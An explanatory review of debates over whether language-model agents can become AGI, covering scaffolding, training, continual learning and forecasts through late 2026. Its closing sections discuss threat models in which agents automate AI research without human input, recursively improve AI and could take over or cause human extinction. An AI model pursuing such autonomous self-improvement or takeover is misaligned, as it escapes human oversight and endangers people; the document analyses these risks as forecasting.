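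Nathan Helm-Burger, who supports Herd's position, pointed out that researchers had expected it to be hard to put a language model in charge of a robot or teach it to see, but several teams managed both fairly quickly. His opponent found the image example unconvincing because an image can be turned into tokens, so a model that predicts tokens can handle it without any new theory. The opponent argued that "agency is not sequence prediction + a few hacks", and expected memory and goal-directed action to need further insights.

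Taken literally, that remark now looks wrong, because the agent that fixed the sales-tax bug was a sequence predictor in a loop with some tools, and it pursued a goal through many steps. Herd had said in the same discussion that existing models could already choose subgoals but needed to get better at it. The objection is still reasonable if "agency" means keeping a large project on course for months, since success on a short task doesn't show that the same design can do this.

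Another critic accepted that developers could build these parts but doubted that they could make them dependable soon. Researchers described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, in 2022. OpenAI took about two years to turn that simple idea into o1, a model that used it systematically. Self-driving cars took around 15 years to go from the DARPA races of 2007 to paid rides in a few cities. Herd replied that people building chatbots had found even crude memory systems useful immediately, although searches became too slow as the store of memories grew. He also pointed out that developers were pursuing several approaches at once, and only one of them, or some combination, had to work.

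### How Herd's 2023 expectations turned out

Herd published the first full version of his argument in April 2023, when AutoGPT was a few weeks old, so his expectations can be compared with what developers later built.

| Herd's expectation in April 2023 | The situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Goal-seeking loops around language models become a focus of AI development | Correct. Codex and Claude Code both work this way |
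| Models use new tools by reading a description of each one | Correct. The scaffold puts a list of tools in the prompt |
| Scripts make the model plan, check its work and notice when it is stuck | Partly. Agents do these things, but developers have trained much of the behaviour into the model |
| Agents recall past events by searching stored records | Partly. Coding agents also depend heavily on notes and summaries |
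| Individuals and small businesses contribute to progress | Partly. Anyone can modify a scaffold, but many of the gains came from training, which is expensive |
| Agents do much of their thinking in readable English | Partly. Codex now also carries forward an encrypted record of earlier work |

He was right about the kind of product, at a time when AutoGPT had accomplished very little, but less accurate about how developers would build it. In 2023 he wrote that a language model by itself can't decide to stop and think, or recognise that a decision is important enough to deserve it. He sketched a script that would do this from outside the model. It would prompt the model for numbers for the expected reward, risk and time pressure, combine them into a score, and call for another round of prediction if the score was below 5. He admitted that this looked "insanely arbitrary". Reasoning models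 now often stop to think without such a rule, because developers rewarded them for correct answers.

In his 2023 essay, Herd warned that continued development of large models might overtake his approach. By 2026 he was writing that reasoning models had largely superseded earlier scaffolds for guiding thought, such as Tree of Thoughts.

A commenter on *Real AGI* had predicted much the same thing, arguing that programmers would not be able to write the connections between subsystems by hand. The commenter thought an AI would have to learn them, and that a single system with clever training might well reach AGI first. Many AI researchers share this suspicion of hand-built structure. They call it the "bitter lesson", after Richard Sutton's essay about how methods that learn from more computing power keep beating methods built on human insight.

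### Training instead of modules

DeepSeek's R1 is one of the clearest demonstrations that training can produce reasoning habits without parts designed for them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the model in January 2025. It had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding right answers without scripting the steps to reach them. R1 learned to go back over its own work, abandon approaches that failed and consider several hypotheses, because these habits led to more right answers.

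Solved problems also provide material for more training. Developers can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the attempts that reached the right answer and train the next model on those. The next model can solve harder problems, and its solutions become training examples in turn.

People who expect training to be enough think something similar will happen with longer tasks. Developers might ask a model to build a booking system for a hotel chain, which would take a human programmer two weeks, and reward it only if the finished system passes a set of tests. A model that loses track of why it chose its database design will usually fail. One that writes useful notes, rereads them at the right moment and tests each part early will succeed more often, so training will strengthen those habits. The developers still have to provide somewhere to keep the notes, but they don't have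 to decide what goes in them. If the tasks are varied enough, training will favor planning and error-checking, which help with nearly every task, over tricks that only work for hotel bookings.

The strongest form of this argument is that reinforcement learning can supply the abilities a language model lacks without anyone having to identify them. It requires only tasks that the model can't complete without the missing ability, plus occasional successes to reward. Herd, by contrast, has to identify each missing ability and think of a way to supply it.

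The weak point is the reward, because it's much harder to check whether someone is running a company well than whether code passes a test. To train an AI as the chief executive of a startup, developers might have to let it run a real one for several years. They would then have a single result that depended partly on luck, and wouldn't know which decisions had mattered. Each trial would cost as much as a startup, and people would have to watch the AI closely to make sure it didn't break the law.

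Human executives bring skills from elsewhere rather than learning by running a million companies, and the training argument relies on models doing the same. OpenAI's o1 offers some evidence of this, since it improved at legal reasoning even though reinforcement learning works best in fields such as mathematics and programming. But legal argument has a lot in common with the step-by-step reasoning that such training rewards, while judging when to fire a sales director is much further from that kind of reasoning.

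Training has another limitation that matters specifically for full AGI. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to take excellent notes, but its weights normally stay fixed when it starts work in an unfamiliar trade. For the model to be full AGI, either notes must be enough for it to learn a new field, or developers must keep training it while it works, which would be one of the additions on Herd's list. Both camps expect a language model with some form of outside memory, and they differ mainly over how much of its behaviour people will have to design.

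### Benchmarks plus gaps

Neither argument so far gives a way to estimate how close language-model systems are. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, proposed one in an online discussion that began in December 2024. He called it "benchmarks + gaps". It doesn't depend on whether modules or training will supply the missing abilities, and it goes like this:

1. Pick an endpoint. Lifland chose AI that makes algorithmic progress in AI five times faster than it would be without any AI built after 2024. He thinks an AI could do this if it handled almost all research engineering, meaning the work of setting up and monitoring experiments. It would also need to be at least as good as the median researcher at a leading AI company at choosing which experiments to run.
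2. Find the benchmark closest to that endpoint. He used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks such as making code run faster.
3. Extrapolate the scores. He gave a chance of roughly 50% that AI would reach the top of RE-Bench by the end of 2025.
4. List the important differences between doing well on the benchmark and reaching the endpoint. His main four were that real tasks take longer, give worse feedback and involve much larger bodies of code, and that AI would need to be much cheaper or faster than people. He also allowed for gaps that he hadn't thought of.
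5. Estimate how long it will take to close each gap, first at the 2024 rate of progress, then with adjustments for future computing power and for help from AI along the way. He found it quite plausible that AI would close them all by the end of 2028.
6. Estimate the time from there to AGI. If research does go five times faster, he thought this might take about a year.

This method is useful because people can disagree with a particular step. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away has to say which gap will take decades, or name one that Lifland left out. He expected the argument to improve as researchers made harder benchmarks and learned how quickly AI closed the gaps between them. He considered the fifth step the most important and was very unsure about it. There was so little data that someone who expected the gaps to take much longer would not have to change their mind after seeing it.

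Steven Byrnes, who thinks AGI may need new concepts, named a gap between the fairly straightforward engineering tasks in RE-Bench and inventing a new approach to AI. Success on those tasks is little evidence that AI can make such an invention, and if AGI requires one, faster engineering might not bring it much closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague of Lifland's, thought this a mediocre addition to the list of gaps, and asked Byrnes why it would take years to close even if research went five times faster. When another commenter found this dismissal unconvincing, Kokotajlo replied that experts had repeatedly said language models could never do some particular thing, then watched them do it a year or two later. He also asked how anyone could measure progress on inventing new approaches, and whether there had really been so little of it. Lifland accepted part of the objection. He agreed that his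 method isn't very informative if AI needs a breakthrough before it can speed up research much and benchmark trends can't predict breakthroughs.

A programmer in the same discussion argued that, even if no breakthrough is necessary, the speed of improvement on benchmarks is a poor guide to how fast AI will close the remaining gaps. Using it that way would be like predicting how quickly a student will learn to run a shop from how quickly their exam results improved. Developers can improve an ability quickly once it has a good benchmark, because they can see which changes raise the score. The remaining gaps exist because nobody can measure those abilities well.

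The programmer used his own job as an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, would have beaten him in a coding competition, and most people with scores like the model's would have been better than him at his work. Yet he didn't think the model could do his job for even an hour without constant help. He called what was missing "dark matter". He found it hard to describe, but suggested it was something like taste, or the ability to look at a messy situation and see what matters.

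Models have improved a great deal since then, so his example no longer describes the best ones. But the bias he identified doesn't depend on a particular model. It would make Lifland's dates too early, by an amount that is hard to estimate because the error comes from abilities that no one has measured.

### Metacognition as the missing ability

In February 2026, in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Herd suggested that a major part of the dark matter is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. ("Slop" here means output that looks convincing but is wrong.) Someone adding three and negative five uses ordinary cognition to get negative two, and metacognition to decide that the answer needs checking. Herd thinks people have many metacognitive skills, and that practice has made most of them so automatic that they no longer notice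 using them. This would explain why a programmer can see that a model lacks something but struggle to name it.

His best evidence comes from Kargupta and colleagues, who in November 2025 compared 18 models with people who talked aloud as they worked on the same problems. The people spent much more time thinking about how to approach a problem. The models often checked claims they had already verified, and they tried fewer strategies on less structured problems, where trying more would have helped.

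The comparison is limited because a model's written chain of reasoning may not show everything it does, and people don't say everything they think. It also used open models that other companies' models had already surpassed. Herd guesses that the newest models have many of the same weaknesses.

He also suggests why ordinary training might be slow to fix the problem. Text is full of grammar, so models learn grammar easily. It contains less explicit reasoning, and very little about how the writer decided what to think about next. Reinforcement learning might help less than people hope, because it may mostly select skills that a model picked up from text instead of building new ones. If that is right, the argument for training alone is weak, since there would be few good habits for the rewards to strengthen.

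But the experiments Herd reviews don't favour designed parts over training. Kargupta and colleagues tried prompting models to use the kind of thinking that had worked best on each type of problem. This helped some models substantially but worsened performance almost as often. They didn't try it on DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in the study, so they couldn't show whether such prompts become more or less useful as models improve. A scaffold called Socratic Self-Refine, which breaks a solution into questions and answers and checks each step, had better results. Its developers reported gains on hard mathematics problems even with GPT-5.

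Training also worked when developers aimed it at the right skill. Double-Checker found that reasoning models asked to criticise their own answers often repeated the same mistake. A modest amount of training on good criticism, combined with repeated rounds of revision, produced large gains on difficult mathematics tests. So these models could learn to criticise themselves, but they hadn't learned it just from being trained to reason.

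Herd takes the most encouragement from a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found signals inside reasoning models that indicated whether an answer was likely to be correct. A separate program could read those signals and stop the model early, saving computing time without reducing accuracy. The models had useful information about their own errors that they weren't fully using. But the signals didn't carry over well from one topic to another, which is a problem for building an AI that can recognise its mistakes in a field it has just started to learn.

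These results make it plausible that metacognition is part of what is missing, and they show that developers can improve it by more than one method. They are weaker evidence that it is most of what is missing, because nearly all of the improvements were in mathematics, where a system can check whether its answer is right. The programmer's complaint was about work where a system can't check this.

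### What would count against the view

Herd's claim about the brain is empirical, but his conclusion depends on it less than it might seem. An AI might use one large network to do work that people do with several brain systems. That would count against designed modules, but the network could still be a language model.

His claim that language models are a good enough general engine matters much more, and researchers could test it. They could take the agent from the earlier example, which moved from running a software business to marine insurance, give it the best available memory and planning tools, and check after six months whether it had become better at insurance. If it had kept accurate records of its mistakes and retrieved them at the right times but still made the same mistakes, the language model would probably be at fault. Several such failures, across different models and trades,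 would seriously weaken Herd's case. If the agent never retrieved the records, the failure would be evidence only against that memory system.

The claim of "modest effort" is harder to refute, because a supporter can always say that the right design is one more year away. But Herd's five-year forecast sets a limit. If no agent can learn new fields as it works by 2030, he will have been wrong about how easy the additions were, even if such an agent arrives later.

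Developers could test the training argument by checking whether skills spread beyond the tasks they can score. For example, they could train a model on long software projects and then have experts judge its work on something different, such as planning a hospital's move to a new building. If longer training kept improving the software results but the hospital plans stayed just as poor, that would suggest that training produces specialists and that the argument's supporters have overestimated how far the habits transfer.

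Lifland's argument could fail even if every trend he relies on continues. AI agents might close all four of his main gaps by handling month-long projects in large codebases, with poor feedback and at low cost. If companies still couldn't hand over their research engineering to these agents, his argument would have left out something important, which would have been hard to predict from the benchmark scores.

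## The view that a different kind of AI is needed

Critics of language models make at least four different objections, though news stories often treat them as one. An experiment could refute one without refuting the others. Steven Byrnes thinks language models learn in the wrong way. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks they reuse existing ideas rather than originate new ones, and Thane Ruthenis thinks their skills stay tied to particular tasks. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus each think the models lack some basic ingredient, though they disagree about which one.

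### Learning that never stops

Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks general intelligence needs to keep learning as it is used, the way a brain does. A language model mostly stops learning after training. A baker's brain changes slightly when she burns a loaf, and after ten years of small changes like that she can run a bakery.

Byrnes's case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the small human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish)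 core of intelligence", a fairly short algorithm that can work out almost anything. He thinks nobody has found this algorithm yet, because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with industrial design. Many economists expect engineers to spend years adapting AI to a job like that, while many people who expect AGI from language models think other AIs will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to adapt the AI, because a person who takes up industrial design learns the job without needing a new kind of brain.

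Byrnes argues that language models can't write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects that they never will, even with better scaffolds and more training. The argument from the brain doesn't establish this, just as birds showed that flight was possible without showing that propellers would fail. Byrnes says he isn't defending the claim in that essay and accepts that he could be wrong.

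In a discussion with Herd, Byrnes also rejected the step from "current AI has this property" to "AGI will have nearly the same property", though he said he wasn't claiming that the first dangerous AGI would have no language model in it. By the same reasoning, someone in 1980 could have concluded that an intelligent computer would have no intuition, because computers at the time couldn't handle it. Similarly, today's models need huge data centres, but Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could train on a single gaming graphics card.

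Byrnes's guess about computing power also relies on a projection, from brains to machines. He can reply that brains are at least an example of general intelligence, while people disagree about whether language models are. Still, relying on this projection makes his figure much less certain than his warning about careless extrapolation.

### The linear algebra test

Byrnes explains his reasoning further in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026). He thinks a model with frozen weights can imitate a learner at a particular stage but can't imitate the learning itself. Suppose a transformer watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps, from random moves to expert play. Its developers then freeze its weights and ask it to continue as the other program would. The other program changed its weights at every step, but the transformer can now change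 only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes on each call.

An ideal imitator of a learner could search through every possible program, eventually find the learner, and run it. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the computations a transformer with fixed weights can perform, and settles on the one that best matches the learner. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to know what a million steps of learning will produce is to carry them out.

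This claim is narrower than the one in his earlier essay. He warns readers not to conclude from it that language models can't reach superintelligence, because developers might add a separate process that keeps updating the weights. He argues that this process would then be doing the learning.

Byrnes proposes an experiment to test whether a long context window can do the same job. Researchers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly expects the model to fail, because each idea in the subject depends on others. The model would have to work out matrices before it could make sense of eigenvectors, and a transformer has a limited number of layers in which to do this on each call. A student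 couldn't understand the textbooks at first either, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could.

The best reply came from a commenter who agreed that current models would fail. A model can write down what its last layers computed, and its first layers can take that text as input on the next call, so the number of layers doesn't limit a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations suited to itself and to try another explanation when one fails. The software also keeps many of the model's intermediate results between tokens, and the commenter thought these could serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

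Byrnes answered that the model's notes are more pages of the textbook, which it reads each time without having learned anything. Another limit is that the model's last layers can send a result back to its first layers only through the token it outputs, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A model can write many tokens and restate a new idea in terms it has already learned, but the restatement gets much longer when ideas build on each other. If explaining each idea takes three ideas from the level below, and none of them repeat, an idea ten levels up unpacks into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, basic ones. People avoid this by learning the ideas at each level until they can treat each one as a single unit.

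The reply seems sound for subjects close to what the model already knows, but weaker for a new subject like linear algebra, where many new concepts build on one another. The commenter added that automating AI research may not require learning such a subject, since the models already know the relevant mathematics and programming.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. It would be expensive, and filtering the text would be hard because statistics, physics and computer graphics all use matrices. A model that passed would refute his central claim about context windows. Researchers could get weaker evidence more cheaply by testing a model on a field that people developed after its training ended.

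### Copied ideas and original ones

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen is concerned more with where a model's ideas come from than with where it stores what it learns. In his terms, a person has an idea "originarily" if they form it themselves, even if someone else had it first. He says small children mostly work out what a chair is from their own experience and then attach the word "chair" to the idea, while language models get the idea from people who already have it.

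His argument about timelines has four steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. People should therefore spread their estimates for AGI over a long period.

Language models seem to threaten the third step. Benson-Tilsen agrees that researchers built something surprisingly general, but argues that people overlook a second lesson of the models' success, which is that holding a conversation or passing an exam takes less general intelligence than researchers had thought.

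He doesn't expect the missing ideas to come from the training text either. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small hunches that made them drop an approach. The training text therefore lacks most of the thinking that produced the proofs.

Demski accepted much of this. He found that a model could teach him category theory like an interactive textbook, but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a slightly new way. He hadn't yet tried this with reasoning models. He still put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, because he thought developers kept raising the limit on what training can produce. Pretraining alone can't take a model much beyond what people write. Training on human preferences can take it as far as people can recognise a good answer, and training on problems with automatic checks can take it further still.

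Demski imagined models reaching the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, everything that follows from combining what people already know. An "inductive closure" would add every pattern that a model could infer from the same material. As evidence that models can do some of this, he cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen.

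Benson-Tilsen thought this showed the less important half of learning, where a mind attaches a new label to things it already understands. The model had already seen plenty of functions, so it hadn't invented the idea of a function.

Another participant, Mateusz, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, arguing that Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness of language models, but there would always be another weakness that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again. Demski added that they don't have to fix everything, because models that automate the laborious parts of research would free people to look for the remaining ideas.

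Benson-Tilsen doubted that free time would help so much. He said that most researchers never have an idea of the necessary kind, and that an exceptional one has several in a lifetime. He also thought the big AI companies were working on the wrong things, so tripling their speed wouldn't matter. He put the chance that their work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

Neither man derived his number from his argument, and Demski openly acknowledged that his was unstable. After talking to Benson-Tilsen, he tended to expect superintelligence to take decades, but after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, he expected it within ten years.

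Demski's strongest point is that reinforcement learning makes models produce their own false starts, which partly makes up for the ones missing from their training text. But this training rewards only attempts that solve a problem someone has already set, and Benson-Tilsen cares more about how people notice that a problem exists. A new proof from a model wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, since the proof might combine familiar ideas. Benson-Tilsen has said he would think AGI was much closer if a model came up with new concepts as good as a human scientist's, about as often, in a field that needed them.

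### Skill as scattered points

In *A Bear Case*, published on 5 March 2025, Thane Ruthenis argued that people misread the uneven abilities of language models. Everyone is bad at some subjects, but a person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, and he thought models often couldn't. In his picture, adapted from Cole Wyeth, a model's abilities are separate points in the space of all problems, each with a small area around it. The points are problems whose solutions were in the training data, and more training adds points without connecting them.

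For instance, an agent might reconcile a shop's accounts correctly in one program but fail in another that follows the same rules with different menus. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI wasn't close if they wouldn't.

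That is too strict, because the practice could pay for itself within a year even if models started learning on the job the year after. But Patel is right that people don't need to rehearse every program they will use.

Ruthenis thought people overlook the problem because they do part of the work themselves. Someone who brainstorms with a model picks the good suggestion out of ten and reads a sensible meaning into a vague one. The choice feels minor, but he thought a model left alone would make it no better than chance. Long projects are harder still, because an agent has to stay on target after the situation has become much more complicated than any pattern it memorised.

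Several of his predictions are now due, or nearly so.

| Prediction in March 2025 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will probably beat the FrontierMath test by the end of 2025 | Wrong about the date. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Probably wrong |
| The evidence will leave little room for rival views by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
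| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks | Disputed |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | No date given, but doubtful in mathematics |
| In the 2030s models will be useful tools, with no AGI or autonomous star engineers among them | Not due |

Ruthenis's second prediction would be right only if GPT-4.5 accounted for more than half of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 on the ten-domain test. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't score GPT-4.5, but Ruthenis considered it only "subtly better" than GPT-4. *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, found that informed people still disagreed about whether language models would lead to AGI, so the third prediction fails.

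The same editorial also supports Ruthenis with its verdict that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful" that year. People disagree about the fourth prediction along similar lines, since Astra's gains in research mathematics didn't raise its overall score with Artificial Analysis. Ruthenis can call those gains a meaningless jump, but the prediction is hard to prove wrong because it discounts good benchmark results in advance.

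He expected that models would not "solve" mathematics, and wrote that if they did, his other predictions might be invalid too. Nobody has solved mathematics as a whole, but the discoveries announced in 2026 went well beyond what he expected.

One of his arguments was already weak when he made it. He claimed that if language models had even the beginnings of real agency, the crude AutoGPT of 2023 would have revealed it. A commenter answered with an example much like Herd's, that of a human genius who couldn't form new memories or stay on task. That person would also be almost useless, but would still be a genius.

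Ruthenis's main claim is easier to test. Commenters suggested having models play newly invented games against average people, or find and finish jobs on freelance websites. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI agents, wanted to try both, because repeating the tests over several years would show whether models were getting better at generalising. If each new model did better at unfamiliar games and jobs without special practice, Ruthenis would be wrong.

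### World models, experience and abstraction

LeCun's objection is that language models learn from descriptions of the world. Writers leave out what everyone can see, such as what happens to a glass when someone pushes it off a table, and a child learns this by watching. He wants an AI to learn a world model from video and other sensory data. If s is the current situation and a is an action, the world model predicts what happens next:

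next situation = f(s, a)

The AI could then plan by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing the one that would reach its goal. LeCun hasn't softened this position. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and he made the same argument in his reply to Musk about learner drivers.

Developers already train many language models on images and sound as well as text. LeCun's claim that text carries too little information could therefore be true without ruling out a model that starts from text and adds other kinds of data. The driving example also suggests a test. If an agent built around a language model could learn to operate an unfamiliar machine through a camera, with about as much practice as a person needs, it would be hard to argue that it lacked a usable model of the world.

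Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that language models learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what happens when it acts. In his view, it needs a goal to judge the results against, and it needs to keep learning from them. A model that only watched video would also fall short.

Reinforcement learning has partly met this demand, since models such as R1 learned from the outcomes of their own attempts. But people chose the problems, and the learning stopped before anyone used the model. Sutton would have to reconsider if an agent that began as a language model kept improving for months from the results of its own work, without further training by its developers.

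Marcus thinks the problem is unreliable abstraction. Anyone who understands that adding zero leaves a number unchanged knows this is true of every number, including ones they have never seen. A neural network trained on examples may be right about numbers like those in the examples but wrong about others. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules exactly. Researchers call this neurosymbolic AI.

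Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, wrote that language models "still aren't reliable", that neurosymbolic AI was beginning to rise and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, though he has an interest in judging his own record favorably. Whether his AGI prediction comes true will depend on whose definition of AGI people use.

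Language-model agents already use symbolic methods, which is the best answer to Marcus but also partly concedes his point. An agent that has to multiply two long numbers can write a line of code and get an exact result. It can still fail to use code when it should, or set the problem up incorrectly, so some of the unreliability remains. A model that handled unfamiliar problems dependably without such tools would be evidence against Marcus's view, but success with the tools might prove him right.

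### The model alone or the whole system

"Language models will never be AGI" can mean that a language model alone won't be AGI, or that no system built around one will be. Herd agrees with the first claim, which is why he wants to add memory and executive function, but he disagrees with the second.

| Critic | The model alone | A system built around it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Not enough | Also not enough, in his 2025 essay. His 2026 argument leaves this open |
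| Benson-Tilsen | Not enough | Very unlikely by 2030, since the key ideas are missing |
| Ruthenis | Not enough | Not with known methods, though a small change to the design might do it |
| LeCun | Not enough | Not if the language model does the main work. It could still handle the language |
| Sutton | Not enough | His argument rules out systems that stop learning, whatever they contain |
| Marcus | Not enough | Possible, if the system also has reliable symbolic parts |

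Byrnes is the clearest opponent of Herd's whole approach. Marcus sounds at least as hostile to language models, but he is in some ways closer to Herd, because both think developers should combine a neural network with other parts. Marcus and Herd disagree about how much of the intelligence the language model supplies.

### How long a new approach might take

Some people who hold this view think the new kind of AI could still arrive fairly soon. Ruthenis guessed in 2025 that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years, and Byrnes guessed 5 to 25. Byrnes also thinks that once a brain-like approach does anything impressive, it may need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.

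Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even critics should take the next few years seriously. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If a years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of waiting at least t more years for the next one is

P = a / (a + t)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

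The calculation is a good reason not to assume that a new paradigm is more than a lifetime away, but it proves less than it seems to. The result depends on which advances are listed. Alexander's list has none between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with many layers, became popular in 1986. The calculation also estimates the chance of any equally big advance, but AGI might need a particular one, or several.

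Alexander adds that AI companies have little reason to risk trying new designs while language models keep improving with size. If progress stalled, he says, they would try the alternatives researchers had already proposed, and they would have enormous computing power to use on whichever worked. Benson-Tilsen would presumably answer that the right alternative may not have been proposed yet.

### When a language model stops being one

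Ruthenis wrote that the next approach to AI might be something completely new or "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If the slight tweak worked, Herd could reasonably say that a language-model system had reached AGI, and Ruthenis could say about the same machine that the old design had failed.

The agent that fixed the sales-tax bug could be changed a little at a time. First, its developers could update its weights every night with what it learned that day. Most people would still call it a language model. Next, they could let the transformer's first layer read what its last layer computed for the previous token, a change mentioned in the discussion of Byrnes's linear algebra test. The system would still predict text, but with a new design. Then they could add a second network, trained on video, that predicts the results of actions and does most of the planning. LeCun would attribute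 any improvement to the second network. Finally, they could replace the original model with a brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects, and let it read the whole internet.

Herd's forecast, read literally, covers even the last version, because that version was trained on human language. Byrnes would see the same machine as proof that he was right.

A commenter on *A Bear Case* thought many small changes might add up to something that people eventually call a new architecture. Ruthenis replied that nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. Others pointed out that AI research often advances in small steps. In one informal contest, programmers made 21 separate improvements that together cut the time to train a small language model to a fifteenth. Ruthenis partly conceded that technologies can change gradually, but still expected AGI to come from a line of research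 that is now out of favour.

He had warned in an earlier essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, that small changes can matter a great deal. An engineer might still think of a system as "just an LLM with some scaffolding and a tiny tweak" after the tweak had removed the limitation that made it safe. The label would then be worse than useless, because the engineer would rely on conclusions that no longer applied.

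A practical way to tell whether an agent is still a language-model system is to replace or remove its parts. If researchers swapped in a much weaker language model and the agent could no longer do anything difficult, its abilities came mostly from the language model. If they removed the new part and the agent lost little except speed, that part was an accessory. By this test, an agent with a calculator is still a language-model system. A robot that could still plan and learn without its language model, but could no longer follow spoken instructions, would not be.

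The test gives a less clear answer for nightly training, because the only separate part to remove is the training process. Suppose the software-business agent moved to marine insurance and mastered it because its developers kept updating its weights. Byrnes would then have been right that fixed weights weren't enough, but wrong to claim in 2025 that language models are the wrong class of algorithm.

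## The view that autonomous competence comes before full generality

An agent that runs a profitable software business but can't learn marine insurance could do a great deal of good or harm without being full AGI. Some people suspect that systems like this will arrive before full AGI. If such an agent could run AI research equally well, the date of full AGI might matter much less than the date when agents become dependable.

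### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov, who often comments on AI forecasts on the LessWrong forum, sketched this possibility in March 2025. He was answering Herd's question about whether language-model agents will be the first AIs able to take over. His argument has four steps:

1. An agent becomes good at using tools, and reliable enough to trust with costly actions. In AI research, starting a large training run would be one.
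2. It works as an engineer, applying methods that people have already settled.
3. This might be enough to keep AI systems improving AI systems, even if the agent can't come up with important new ideas.
4. The process eventually produces the missing abilities, without any human input.

The last step is surprising because the agent has to produce abilities it doesn't have. Nesov suggested how this could work in a 2026 discussion called *Sparks of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI). He thinks reinforcement learning with automatic checks is the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. He doesn't expect note-taking, or other learning after release, to make a model good at chess any time soon. But an agent that could do the training itself could set up chess games, reward wins and train the next model on them, so that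 its successor would be good at chess even though the agent still wasn't.

Chess suits this method because every game has a result, but nobody can write an automatic check for an important idea that no one has had yet. Nesov is encouraged by progress in mathematics. Relatively small models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and language models have solved some open technical problems. He concludes that the training does more than bring out skills a model already had. That seems reasonable for mathematics, but it is weak evidence that the training would ever produce an agent that notices a problem nobody has set.

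Nesov cautioned in his original comment that even if the process works, the agent's lack of ideas might cancel out its speed, and human-led research would still be faster. For example, an agent that ran experiments ten times as fast as a human team but learned a tenth as much from each one would progress no faster than the team. If chips were scarce, it would progress more slowly, because it couldn't run ten times as many experiments and would waste chips on uninformative ones. Nesov thought that if human-led research did remain faster, its main limit might be the supply and cost of computing power.

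He also doesn't consider this the most likely route to AGI. In 2026 he described it as what would cause AGI if AGI came in 2026 or 2027. His median date was 2032 or 2033, and he thought AGI would most likely come from breakthroughs that nobody had made yet or from unexpected results of using more computing power.

Abram Demski found a similar argument persuasive. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he said that *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of the next few years, had convinced him that language models can be heading for superintelligence as long as they keep improving at the abilities that drive AI research, even if they don't improve steadily at everything. Benson-Tilsen would presumably reject Nesov's fourth step, since he doesn't think faster work on existing methods will supply the missing ideas.

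### Dangerous systems that aren't AGI

Thane Ruthenis thinks language models might transform the world or destroy it without ever becoming AGI. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he said he had spent months trying the best models on mathematics and programming, and was more certain than ever that they wouldn't scale to AGI. But he still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes that includes a transformed economy and human extinction. He thought that if agents came to handle tasks longer than a month, they might automate AI research within the current approach and produce a model capable of killing everyone.

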